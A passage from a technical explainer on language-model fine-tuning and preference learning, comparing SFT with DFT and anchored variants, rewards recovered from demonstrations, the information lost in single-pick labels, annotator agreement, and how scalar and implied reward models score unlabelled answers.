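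| Medicine, LLaMA-2-7B, 10,000 examples | Zhu and colleagues | 31.38 | 33.37 | 29.19 |
| Medicine, LLaMA-2-7B, 100,000 examples | Zhu and colleagues | 31.38 | 35.71 | 38.06 |
| Factual questions | Wu and colleagues | 31.24 | 36.62 | 30.14 |
| Figfont puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | Li, Qiu and colleagues | 0.00 | 35.20 | 0.00 |

DFT fails most clearly on the figfont puzzles, which use words drawn with keyboard characters. Before training, models gave the correct tokens an average probability of about 0.01, compared with about 0.8 for mathematics and 0.5 for medicine. At a probability of 0.01, DFT's gradient is a hundred times smaller than SFT's, so the vanishing signal returns, now at the level of single tokens. Li, Qiu and colleagues conclude that DFT suits tasks that pre-training has already covered well and that SFT suits unfamiliar ones. They found the same pattern in general instruction tuning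 on open-ended prompts, where SFT did better with a 3-billion-parameter model, but the DFT-style loss improved relative to SFT as model size increased to 14 billion parameters.

Even in mathematics, the size of DFT's advantage over SFT is uncertain. When Gan and colleagues reran the comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, SFT scored 60.66% on their MATH test and DFT scored 64.35%. Wu and colleagues had reported 43.76% for SFT and 64.89% for DFT on the related Math500 set. The studies differ mainly in their SFT scores, since the DFT scores almost agree. Sampling at temperature 1.0 may be part of the reason, because it lowers the score of a model that leaves some probability on bad tokens, and DFT concentrates probability more sharply than SFT.

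Zhu and colleagues attribute DFT's instability to drift, in which DFT favours texts that are already likely under the policy and so makes them even more likely. Their remedy, Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning (ASFT), adds a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. A model trained with ASFT on 10,000 medical examples scored 42.03%, well above both SFT and DFT.

Repeated training makes the drift easier to see. In *Success Can Still Fail*, Ng and Dodgson (2026) gave an agent the task of deleting disposable files without harming protected ones, and trained each new version on recent versions' successful attempts plus a fixed set of examples. After six rounds, agents trained with SFT succeeded 3.2% of the time, compared with 22.2% for DFT and 61.5% for ASFT. SFT with only the KL penalty reached 3.0%, so neither the penalty nor DFT's reweighting was enough by itself.

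### How much the identity explains

DFT's success in mathematics doesn't show that the identity explains why SFT sometimes generalises poorly. The gradient of any log-probability can be rewritten as an average over another distribution by inserting a weight, and this doesn't change training. The unbounded variance that Zhu and colleagues attribute to the implicit reward as π(y\*|x) approaches zero is the variance of an estimate made from the policy's samples, and SFT never makes that estimate.

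The identity also leaves open how to correct SFT. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) starts from the same view of SFT as a policy gradient, but argues that SFT lacks a baseline. It subtracts the model's current success probability from the reward of 1, so material the model already handles well counts for less. DFT does nearly the reverse and gives less weight to material the model handles poorly.

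A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve a reward, fits the mathematics results about as well. When a model is already good at the subject, the tokens it gives a low probability may be mostly accidents of wording, and copying them does harm. Li, Qiu and colleagues kept the ordinary SFT loss but skipped every token to which the model gave a probability below 0.2. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B then averaged 32.04%, about the same as with the DFT-style loss. In a further test, the least likely tenth of the tokens accounted for most of the damage from SFT.

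The loss is not always the main cause when fine-tuning makes a model worse. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* (2026) studies small models that get worse at mathematics after training on highly rated solutions. The same decline appeared with DFT, which the paper takes as evidence that the main cause is the data.

### Generalisation through the policy

Fine-tuned models improve on prompts outside their training data, although SFT rewards only a single string per prompt. In Wu and colleagues' main experiment, even ordinary SFT raised accuracy on Math500 from 31.66% to 43.76%.

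The improvement comes from the network, whose weights serve every output at once. Suppose an SFT step of size η raises the log-probability of y\*. To a first approximation, the log-probability of any other output y′, for the same prompt or a different one (x′), changes by

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\;\approx\;\eta\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$$

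The dot product is large and positive when the probabilities of the two texts depend on the same weights in the same way. Training on A will probably also raise the probability of short explanations for children on other prompts, such as questions about rainbows or sunsets. Pre-training has already taught the network a lot about what such texts have in common, and SFT relies on that knowledge. *Why do we need RLHF*, a post on the Alignment Forum, raises the related possibility that a model handles an unfamiliar instruction by inferring the task from the prompt.

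The formula has no term for the quality of y′, so any preference for E over F is a by-product of the network, as it was with exact match. The spillover can also do harm. The SFT run that improved Math500 lowered accuracy on the harder OlympiadBench from 15.88% to 12.63%.

In *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this by training a model on only the preferred answers from Anthropic's collection of human-labelled answer pairs. On test pairs, the model gave the rejected answers a higher probability than the preferred ones. An answer's probability also depends on its length, so the comparison doesn't measure quality alone. Still, learning to write preferred answers did not teach the model to tell them from rejected ones.

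### Rewards recovered from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would make the behaviour optimal. Li, Li and colleagues look for the reward whose best KL-penalised policy gives the demonstrations the highest probability. They prove that this is equivalent to

$$\max_r\,\min_\pi\;\mathbb E\left[\frac{r(x,y^*)-r(x,\tilde y)}{\beta}+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)\right]$$

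where ỹ is a sample from the policy π. Training alternates between two steps. The first raises the reward of the demonstration and lowers the reward of the policy's own sample. The second trains the policy on the updated reward. The contrast resembles the one behind reward models fitted to human choices, except that no person has compared the two texts.

The method therefore assumes that the policy's samples are worse than the demonstrations. Lowering the sample's reward is right when the sample is F, but when it is E, the reward model learns to penalise a good paraphrase. More generally, the reward falls for anything that is more common in the samples than in the demonstrations, whether or not it is a fault. The assumption is reasonable when experts write the demonstrations and the policy is weak, but less so for A, which is only the best of four samples from the policy itself.

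A cheaper version needs no separate reward model. It uses the log-ratio of the policy to the starting model as the reward, which gives the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid x)$$

If ỹ is a fresh sample from the current policy, the second term averages to zero because the probabilities of all outputs add up to 1, leaving only the SFT gradient. The working algorithm reuses samples from earlier versions of the policy and passes the difference between the two log-ratios through a logistic function, so any systematic gain over SFT has to come from those two changes.

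The gains were small. The average score on six benchmarks rose from 59.48% to 61.03% for a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT. A 1.4-billion-parameter model rose from 37.27% to 37.69%, while more SFT left it at 37.27%. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), an earlier method that is a special case of this one, reached 61.02% on the larger model. The version with a separate reward model also beat SFT, but the same outside reward model both selected its 10,000 demonstrations and graded the results.

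Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, recover a reward from SFT itself. They prove that SFT on tokens is a special case of inverse Q-learning, a form of inverse reinforcement learning, provided that later tokens count as much as earlier ones and nothing but convexity constrains the reward. Their reward for each token is

$$\hat r_t=\log\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)-\log\pi_{\text{half}}(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

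where π_half is a copy of the model saved halfway through SFT. A token earns a positive reward if the second half of training made it more likely. This replaces the assumption about samples with another one, that the later model is better than the earlier one and that the difference between them points towards quality.

They ran SFT on four base models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with 100,000 demonstrations, then trained them further with this reward on the same prompts. Across three tests, GPT-4o judged the new models better than the SFT models in 55% to 67% of comparisons, compared with 51% to 59% for SPIN. Without the halfway model, the new models' win rate fell to between 40% and 51% because the policy learned to stop early. Log-probabilities are never positive, so every extra token lowers the reward.

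Unlike exact match, both kinds of recovered reward can score E and F differently. But neither reward uses answers B, C and D, which the person read before choosing A.

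## What a single pick leaves out

For the sky prompt, a person read four answers and picked A, and the developer stored only that letter. That record omits how the person would have ranked B, C and D, how much the answers differed in quality, any ties, whether A was actually good, why the person chose it, and whether other people would have agreed.

Picking A as the best of four answers is consistent with six rankings, including "A, C, B, D" and "A, D, B, C". It is also consistent with ratings of 6 for A, 5 for C, and 3 and 1 for the others, where C is nearly as good as A, and with ratings of 6 for A and 2, 2 and 1 for the others, where A is much better than the rest. A reader who thought A and C equally good still had to choose one of them.

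A pick is also purely relative. *Preference learning in shades of gray*, a 2026 paper on reward modelling, points out that such labels teach a model how to order answers but not what makes an answer good in absolute terms. If all four answers had been as bad as D, the person would have picked the least bad one, and whole-text match would have rewarded the policy for writing it.

The reasons for a choice matter most when every candidate has a fault. In Ziegler and colleagues' summarising tasks, labellers often had to weigh accuracy against coverage, grammar and repetition. The researchers suspected that some labellers mainly checked whether a summary copied sentences from the article, a quick way to confirm accuracy. The data doesn't show which picks were made this way. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking people to describe a problem or propose a correction instead, because two people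 who disagree about which fault is worst may still agree that both faults are real.

### Counting the loss

A label with N possible outcomes carries at most log₂ N bits. A pick from k candidates has k outcomes, while a full ranking has k! (k factorial).

| Label | From 4: bits at most | From 4: pairs settled | From 9: bits at most | From 9: pairs settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pick | 2.00 | 3 of 6 | 3.17 | 8 of 36 |
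| Best two, in order | 3.58 | 5 of 6 | 6.17 | 15 of 36 |
| Full ranking | 4.58 | 6 of 6 | 18.47 | 36 of 36 |

Picking the best of k candidates settles 2/k of the pairwise comparisons, so the share shrinks as k grows. After a pick from nine candidates, the other eight could still be ranked in 40,320 different orders.

The bit counts are upper limits, and some of those bits are noise. If the four sky answers were equally good, people would pick each one a quarter of the time. Each pick would then carry the full 2 bits, but the letter picked would be random.

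### Keeping the losers or discarding them

A developer who keeps B, C and D can recover part of what a pick leaves out by collecting more picks. The usual tool is the Plackett–Luce model, which gives each candidate a score r and assumes that a person picks candidate i from the set S with probability

$$P(i\mid S)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j\in S}e^{r_j}}$$

Suppose 1,000 people see the four answers, and 600 choose A, 250 choose C, 125 choose B and 25 choose D. People choose C twice as often as B, so C's score is higher by log 2, or 0.69. They choose B five times as often as D, so B's score is higher by log 5, or 1.61, and nobody had to compare B with D directly.

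Saha and Gopalan (2018) build an algorithm on this idea in *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences*. The algorithm takes one item as a reference and counts how often each other item wins before the reference wins again. An item's average count estimates the ratio of its exponentiated score to the reference's. Saha and Gopalan prove that, if choices follow the Plackett–Luce model, single picks are enough to rank a whole collection to any desired accuracy.

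Picks are a slow way to learn which of two less popular answers is better, because a pick provides evidence about that only when one of the two wins. In 100 picks with the shares above, B or D would win about 15 times, and only those picks would help compare B with D, whereas all of 100 full rankings would place one above the other.

Some information is missing from picks no matter how many a developer collects. Adding 10 to every answer's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the developer can't tell from the picks whether A is good or merely better than the rest. The picks also don't include people's reasons. Disagreement affects the share of picks each answer gets, but with only one pick per person, the developer can't tell whether 1,000 people all waver between the answers or 600 firmly prefer A and 400 firmly prefer something else.

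The recovered scores also depend on the model being right. Under Plackett–Luce, the odds of A against C don't change when another candidate joins the set. But if a near-copy of A were added, the people who liked A would probably split between the two copies, leaving about 300 picks for each and 250 for C. The odds of A against C would fall from 2.4:1 to 1.2:1, although neither text had changed. This matters in practice when one policy writes all the candidates, since they are often alike.

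Discarding B, C and D is worse. A developer who has only the text of A can't tell whether it beat three good answers or three poor ones like D. Storing winners from many prompts doesn't solve the problem. If most winners open with a friendly question, the reason may be that readers like such openings, or that the policy writes them so often that readers rarely saw anything else. The rejected answers would help distinguish these explanations.

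Whole-text match ignores the rejected answers even when the developer has kept them. The pick doesn't show whether C or D is better, but the reward gives both 0, as if they were equal.

### Why larger candidate sets barely help

*PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018), a companion paper by Saha and Gopalan, bears on whether a pick from nine answers gives more information than a pick from two. It studies how many picks an algorithm needs to find a near-best item in a fixed collection of n. In each round the algorithm chooses k items and sees one winner, drawn from the Plackett–Luce model. It can use earlier results to choose the next set, and it can repeat a set any number of times. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must return an item whose chance of beating the best one is more than ½ − ε.

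The number of rounds is of the order

$$\frac{n}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac1\delta$$

When each round reveals only the best item, the lower bound on the number of rounds doesn't depend on the set size k, so large sets give the same rate as pairs. If each round instead reveals the best m items in order, the lower bound falls by a factor of m, and Saha and Gopalan's algorithms come within logarithmic factors of it. They found the same pattern in their paper on ranking the whole collection.

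Saha and Gopalan explain that a larger set tests more items at once, but more items also compete for a single top place, and the two effects cancel. Fisher information measures how precisely data determine unknown quantities. For one pick among k equally good candidates, the Fisher information summed over their scores is 1 − 1/k, which is 0.5 for two candidates, 0.75 for four and 0.89 for nine, and never reaches 1. Each of the n scores needs information of order 1/ε², so the number of rounds must grow like n/ε² whatever the set size.

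Picking the best of four answers shows that it beats each of the other three, but gives only as much information as one and a half separate pairwise comparisons. The three results overlap, because an answer that beats one rival is more likely to beat another. A ranking works like a series of picks, each from the candidates that remain, so the information from the picks adds up. On a scale where one pairwise comparison counts as 0.5, the total is 1.92 for four candidates and 6.17 for nine.

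These results may not carry over to language models. In a typical preference dataset, each prompt has its own answers and one person picks from them once, so there is no fixed collection to query repeatedly. A reward model also applies what it learns from one text to similar texts, whereas Saha and Gopalan give every item a separate score. Their bounds are for the hardest cases and are measured in rounds, not in the time people spend reading.

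The advantage of rankings also depends on people ordering the lower places as the Plackett-Luce (PL) model assumes. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) prove that rankings of K items can reduce the number of questions people must answer by a factor of up to K. Their proof puts K/2 copies of the same two items into one ranking and counts the result as K/2 independent comparisons. A real person would order every copy the same way, and they warn that the saving "might be an artifact of the PL model".

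### Richer labels in practice

Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, tested different labels on language models with a method called Ranked Choice Preference Optimization. It extends Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The score of answer i is

$$s_i=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{\rho(y_i\mid x)}$$

where ρ is again the starting model. Training adjusts the policy so that these scores make the recorded choices likely. Under the Plackett–Luce model, the losses for a pair, for a single pick and for the best k answers in order are

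$$-\log\frac{e^{s_w}}{e^{s_w}+e^{s_l}},\qquad -\log\frac{e^{s_w}}{\sum_{i\in S}e^{s_i}},\qquad -\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{i\in S_j}e^{s_i}}$$

Here w is the winner, l is the loser, and S_j is the candidate set without the answers already placed above j.

Tang and Feng also used Mallows-RMJ, a choice model that depends only on how candidates are ranked. In this model, a candidate's chance of winning falls by a constant factor for each member of the set that ranks above it. The loss for a single pick is a smoothed count of the losers that the policy scores above the winner. The loss gives more weight to prompts where the language model's next words are more predictable, which they take as a sign that preferences are more settled.

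The model being trained wrote five answers to each of about 64,000 prompts, and a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, ranked them in place of a human annotator. Tang and Feng then reduced each ranking to a single pick or the best two. For the pairwise labels, they kept the best and worst answers, so even these simplest labels depended on the full ranking.

The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, and Arena-Hard compares them with an older GPT-4 model's on 500 technical prompts. GPT-4.1-mini judged both comparisons.

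| Choice model | Label | AlpacaEval 2 wins | Same, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 24.4% | 24.8% | 23.6% |
| Plackett–Luce | Best and worst (DPO) | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% |
| Plackett–Luce | Pick from five | 48.1% | 41.3% | 35.6% |
| Plackett–Luce | Best two of five | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% |
| Mallows-RMJ | Best and worst | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% |
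| Mallows-RMJ | Pick from five | 51.2% | 39.2% | 36.3% |
| Mallows-RMJ | Best two of five | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% |

Under Plackett–Luce, moving from pairs to picks added almost 8 points to the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 but almost nothing to the length-adjusted win rate, so much of the gain may come from longer answers. Adding the second-best answer helped only under Mallows-RMJ, and even there the gain of 1.8 points in the raw win rate is about the size of its standard error. The choice of model mattered at least as much as the label, since pairs under Mallows-RMJ gave a higher raw win rate than the best two answers under Plackett–Luce.

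Longer rankings brought no further improvement on AlpacaEval 2. With the full order of all five answers, Mallows-RMJ had a win rate of 51.1%, the same as with a single pick. The advantage of richer labels also disappeared when GPT-5-mini judged the answers on Arena-Hard, where Mallows-RMJ's win rate was 27.4% with pairs, 25.4% with single picks and 25.8% with the best two.

Tang and Feng also broke each best-two label into its implied pairs and trained DPO on all of them. Training took 11.5 hours instead of 3.5, and the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was only 38.5%, lower than for DPO with one pair per prompt. A more detailed label can therefore make training worse if the method uses it poorly.

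*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) also used a machine annotator, a vision-language model that ranked three to five images of a simulated robot arm at work. In two of three tasks, the most successful preference-based method used rankings, either whole or broken into pairs. Neither experiment tests whether a person's second and third choices are worth paying for, since both used machine annotators, and one reward model scoring every answer is far more consistent than a crowd of labellers.

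### One pick is one draw

To measure how consistent people are, Ziegler and colleagues gave 5% of their questions to five labellers each, and two of the authors later answered a sample of 100. The appendix reports how often two people chose the same answer out of four:

| Who chose | Positive sentiment | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two authors | 62% | 61% |
| An author and a hired labeller | 44% | 38% |
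| Two hired labellers | 38% | 46% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% |

The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between authors and hired labellers, but the appendix, which has the full breakdown, gives them as the agreement between pairs of hired labellers.

With agreement this low, it makes sense to treat a stored pick as one draw from a distribution. If people choose independently and candidate i has probability pᵢ, two people agree with probability Σpᵢ². With four candidates, 38% agreement puts the favourite's probability between 42% and 56%, if every question is equally contentious. One hired labeller would then pick the group's favourite only about half the time, and whole-text match would score the favourite 0 the rest of the time. The authors, with 62% agreement, would each pick their group's favourite about three-quarters of the time.

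Agreement is higher on pairs, where random guessing would produce 50% agreement. In *TaP* (2025), a study of automated preference labelling, people agreed on nearly 80% of pairs in a sample of 300 prompts. By the same reasoning, one person's label would match the majority's choice about 89% of the time. Language models agreed with one another on more than 90% of the pairs, so a dataset labelled by models can overstate how much people agree.

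People can disagree about the best answer without being careless. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews evidence that disagreement can come from ambiguous wording, different interpretations or different values. For example, a parent might honestly choose A and a physics teacher B. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some labels come from people who had no preference. It recommends that developers find out how strong the signal is before deciding how to combine labels.

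Disagreement may be normal when people judge answers to open-ended questions. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected many ratings of alternative answers to the same questions, and on some pairs people split almost evenly among the available options. A single pick doesn't show whether people split this way or all agreed.

Training on conflicting picks as though they came from one person can harm a reward model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the paper on the reward model that labelled Tang and Feng's data, reports that mixing pairs with opposite preferences made reward models learn irrelevant cues such as text formatting. Writing down beforehand what each pair should test helped to prevent this, because it supplied some of the reasons that the picks left out.

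Another remedy is to keep each person's label. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that the HelpSteer2 dataset first included only the average score from five annotators and later added the individual scores. A developer can use the individual scores to predict a spread of opinions instead of one number. But on a fixed budget, buying several labels per prompt means covering fewer prompts, so someone who wants broad coverage may reasonably prefer one label per prompt.

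### Several right answers

A prompt such as "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers. Suppose the candidates are "red", "green", "brown" and "chair", and a person picks "red". The label ranks "green" below "red", just as it does "chair". Exact match would then give "green" a reward of 0, even though it is a single word and easy to sample.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a test for reward models, includes 102 prompts of this kind in a part called Ties. To do well, a reward model must score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between the correct and wrong answers must be larger than the spread among the correct ones. Without that larger gap, training would push the policy towards a favourite colour at least as hard as towards a correct answer.

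Among the leading models that Malik and colleagues list, Ties scores ranged from 67.2 to 90.6. The model with the best overall score, a version of Skywork-Reward-V2, scored 81.2 on Ties, lower than several models with worse overall scores. Being good at finding one best answer evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will treat equally good answers evenly.

The other five parts of the benchmark each have one right answer among four, the same format as a single pick. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which used the benchmark to evaluate a newer way of judging answers, left Ties out because it didn't fit the study's setting. Rankings also force a choice between equally good answers unless people can declare a tie. For example, a full ranking of the rainbow answers would put "red" and "green" in an arbitrary order.

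### When a single pick is enough

Single picks are attractive because people can make them quickly and developers can check them easily. Finding the best of four candidates takes three comparisons, while ranking all four can take five. With nine candidates, the figures are eight and at least 19. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that rankings carry more information but take annotators more effort.

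Much of the trouble with the ratings that Ziegler and colleagues abandoned was quality control. Two good labellers could use the 1-to-10 scale differently. When many scores bunched at 7 and 8, a careless labeller could go undetected by using a simple strategy. Labellers also shifted their standards as the policy changed. With picks, the labelling company could mix in questions on which trusted people already agreed and remove workers who often got them wrong.

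Picks worked well on the researchers' simpler tasks. People preferred text from a model trained on 5,000 picks for positive sentiment to the original model's text 88% of the time. A model trained on 20,000 picks did about equally well, winning 52% of comparisons against the first. For summaries, the researchers used 60,000 labels and thought poor data quality was the main limit. More detailed labels from the same hurried workers might not have helped.

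The argument for picks is weaker if people can reliably rank the outputs they didn't pick. While a policy is learning, many of its outputs resemble C or D, so the reward has to distinguish between them. A developer can also ignore the lower places in a ranking after collecting it, but can't recover them from a single pick.

Some additions to a single pick take less work than a full ranking. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses the time people take to answer as a sign of how strongly they prefer one option, which gives some information about the gaps between options without another question. A developer can also ask for the second-best answer. With four candidates, this takes about one more comparison and gives the order of five of the six pairs. Under the Plackett–Luce model, it nearly doubles the information about the scores, from 0.75 to 1.42, if people choose the second answer as carefully as the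 first.

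## How a learned reward model scores answers nobody labelled

Developers train a reward model to score A above B, C and D. The model computes the score from the text, so it can also score E, F or anything else the policy writes.

### From a pick to a score

Developers usually start from a pretrained language model, whose final layer computes the next-token probabilities from a long list of numbers called the hidden state. To get a reward model, they replace that layer with one that outputs a single number. They feed in the prompt and the whole answer, take the hidden state h at the last token, and compute

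$$r(x,y)=u\cdot h(x,y)$$

where u is a list of weights as long as h. Lambert describes this as the default design, and people call the result a scalar reward model. Ziegler and colleagues copied the rest of the network from the policy's starting model and gave u random values.

The network scores each answer separately, and the scores come together only in the loss. If b is the answer the person picked, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Plackett–Luce model gives to that pick:

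$$\mathcal L=-\log\frac{e^{r_b}}{\sum_i e^{r_i}}$$

Ziegler and colleagues used this loss for their best-of-four picks, though the formula printed in their paper lacks the minus sign. With only a winner w and a loser l, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the winner's term gives the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(w\text{ beats }l)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_w-r_l)}}=\sigma(r_w-r_l),\qquad \mathcal L=-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$$

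The difference between two answers' scores therefore predicts what share of people would prefer the higher-scoring one. A one-point lead predicts 73%, and a three-point lead predicts 95%.

Suppose that, partway through training, the model gives the four sky answers these scores:

| Answer | Score | Predicted chance of being picked | Push on the score when the person picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.644 | +0.356 |
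| C | 1 | 0.237 | −0.237 |
| B | 0 | 0.087 | −0.087 |
| D | −1 | 0.032 | −0.032 |

The last column is the slope of the loss with its sign reversed. For the picked answer, it equals 1 minus the predicted chance, and for each of the others it equals the negative of the predicted chance. If the scores moved by these amounts, A's predicted chance would rise from 0.644 to 0.755.

The pushes add up to zero, so the upward push on A's score equals the combined downward push on the others. C gets the largest downward push because its score was the closest to A's, while D hardly moves because the model already gave it a low probability of being picked. The pushes are larger when the person picks an answer the model rated unlikely. If the person had picked D, its score would have received a push of +0.968, and A's a push of −0.644.

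Training on one reader's pick can push down the score of a decent answer like C, but the effect averages out over many readers. The average push on an answer is the share of people who would pick it minus the chance the model predicts for it. Of the 1,000 imaginary readers from earlier, 60% picked A and 25% picked C, so training on all their picks would lower A's score slightly and raise C's. The scores settle when the predicted chances equal the real shares. With one label per prompt, this averaging has to happen across similar answers to different prompts.

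### Scoring E and F

The pick of A also changes the scores of texts that weren't in the candidate set, because every score uses the same weights. The effect is easiest to see if only u is trained and the hidden states stay fixed. After one step with learning rate η on the sky label, the score of any other text y′ changes by

$$\Delta r(y')=\eta\;h(y')\cdot\big(0.356\,h_A-0.237\,h_C-0.087\,h_B-0.032\,h_D\big)$$

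Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, derive the version of this formula for pairs. Each dot product measures how similarly the network represents two texts. With some invented similarities, E and F would change as follows:

| Output | Similarity to A | to C | to B | to D | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E (good paraphrase) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | +0.108 η |
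| F (falsehood) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | +0.104 η |

Both scores rise by nearly the same amount, because F shares A's simple, friendly style.

A wide gap, such as the earlier scores of 2 for E and −1 for F, needs labels from other prompts. For example, a labeller might compare two answers to why the sea is salty, and pick a simple true one over an equally simple false one. The answers have the same style, so style largely cancels in the difference between their hidden states, leaving mostly what distinguishes a true account from a false one. If the network represents that distinction in the same way for questions about the sea and the sky, training on this label raises E's score and lowers F's. If the hidden states don't contain the distinction at all, training u cannot separate E from F.

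In practice developers train the whole network, so the hidden states can change too. Razin and colleagues trained all the weights in their experiments, and the results still fitted the formula's predictions.

### No natural zero

People's picks determine the scores only up to an added constant. This constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because people compare only answers to the same prompt. A score of 2 on one prompt and 1 on another is therefore no evidence that the first answer is better.

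Developers therefore choose the zero point. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the starting model's outputs had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Ouyang and colleagues added a constant so that the answers their labellers wrote had a mean score of 0. A score of +1 would mean that an answer is better than the starting model's typical output in the first case, and better than a typical labeller's answer in the second.

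Adding a constant to every score makes no difference in much of reinforcement learning, because subtracting the average reward on the prompt removes it. The constant matters when a score has to be compared with a fixed number. For example, Ziegler and colleagues gave a reward of −1 to any continuation without a full stop in the required place. This was a penalty only because −1 was one standard deviation below the starting model's average. Likewise, a developer who wants to discard every answer below some absolute standard needs ratings or reference answers to set the cut-off.

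### Two million continuations from 5,000 picks

Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the most positive, or the most vividly descriptive, of four short continuations of a passage of fiction. They trained a reward model on 5,000 such picks and used it to score 2 million continuations while training the policy, which is 400 for every human pick. On 1,024 new passages, labellers preferred the policy trained for descriptiveness to the starting model 86% of the time, close to the 88% for positive sentiment. Results got noticeably worse only when the reward model was trained on fewer than 5,000 picks.

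The researchers also trained a policy to score highly on an existing classifier that recognised positive product reviews. Labellers preferred the policy trained on human picks in 77% of cases, presumably because happy passages in novels have little in common with positive product reviews.

To measure how much is lost by training on a learned reward model instead of the preference it imitates, one experiment replaced the human labeller with the same classifier, which always picked the continuation it scored highest. With 20,000 to 60,000 of these simulated picks, training on the learned reward raised the classifier's score nearly as much as training on the classifier directly. Real labellers are noisier, so the result shows what is possible with consistent labels.

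Summaries were harder than the two style tasks. Labellers preferred the policy whose reward model was trained on fresh picks from the changing policy's output, as well as picks from the starting model's summaries, over the policy whose reward model was trained only on the latter. They preferred it 64% of the time on Reddit posts and 65% on news articles. Fresh picks made no clear difference on the style tasks. A reward model seems to need labels on text fairly close to what it will later score, and 5,000 picks covered the short continuations better than 60,000 covered the summaries.

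### InstructGPT's rankings

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's reward model on rankings instead of single picks. It had 6 billion parameters, since one with 175 billion was sometimes unstable in training. They split each ranking into all its pairs and averaged the Bradley–Terry loss over them:

$$\mathcal L=-\frac{1}{\binom K2}\sum_{(w,l)}\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$$

In the sky example, the ranking "A, C, B, D" pushes C's score up, unlike the single pick, because the ranking includes C's wins over B and D. Before division by the six pairs, the pushes are +0.435 for A, +0.119 for C, −0.119 for B and −0.435 for D.

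Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the pairs into one large dataset, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. In a ranking of nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs, so one pass through the shuffled data could use the same text for eight updates. Putting all the pairs from a prompt into a single update removed the overfitting. It also reduced computation, because the network had to process each answer only once.

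Lambert says most people still train reward models with one pass through the data. But Malik and colleagues, who trained their own reward models while building RewardBench 2, found that more than one pass can help.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the scores reflected one group's taste by splitting their labellers into five groups, training reward models on four and testing them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the labellers they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the fifth group with 69.6%. The drop is small, but all five groups came from the same screened team of about 40 contractors, so the test gives little evidence of how well the models would predict the choices of people selected in another way.

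The labellers agreed with each other only about 72% of the time, so even a model that always predicted the majority view would miss many labels. If every pair were equally contentious, such a model would be right about 84% of the time. If people all agreed on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, it would be right only 73% of the time, and the InstructGPT reward models, with an accuracy of 72%, would already be close to the limit. The published figures don't show which case is closer to the truth.

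### Scores implied by a policy

A policy trained with DPO can also score answers, using β log(π/ρ), so a developer could skip the separate reward model. Razin and colleagues compared this implied score with an ordinary scalar reward model. They trained both from the same six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the same pairs and with the same Bradley–Terry loss.

| Training pairs | Test pairs | Scalar reward model | Implied score |
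|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New pairs from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same test pairs, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | A different set of mathematics pairs | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

A scalar reward model handles new wording better than a score implied by next-token probabilities. A has "The air bounces" where E has "Air knocks". Next-token probabilities add up to 1, so training that makes "bounces" more likely after such an opening can make "knocks" less likely. E's implied score may then fall as A's rises, although the two sentences mean the same thing. The scalar model computes its score from hidden states, which tend to be close together for texts with similar meanings.

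Razin and colleagues isolated this effect in a small experiment. They wrote four replies that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained both kinds of model to prefer agreement. Both ranked the original replies perfectly. On paraphrases of those replies, the scalar models were still right every time, but the implied scores were right only about 2% of the time, because the models behind them had learned to prefer certain words.

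Another possible explanation is that a policy must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them, which is harder. The researchers tested this with the puzzle of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such a route is easy to recognise but hard to find. The policy's implied score identified correct routes in 99.3% of new cases, slightly better than the scalar model's 98.0%. The same policy never wrote a correct route itself, so it had learned to recognise correct answers without learning to write them.

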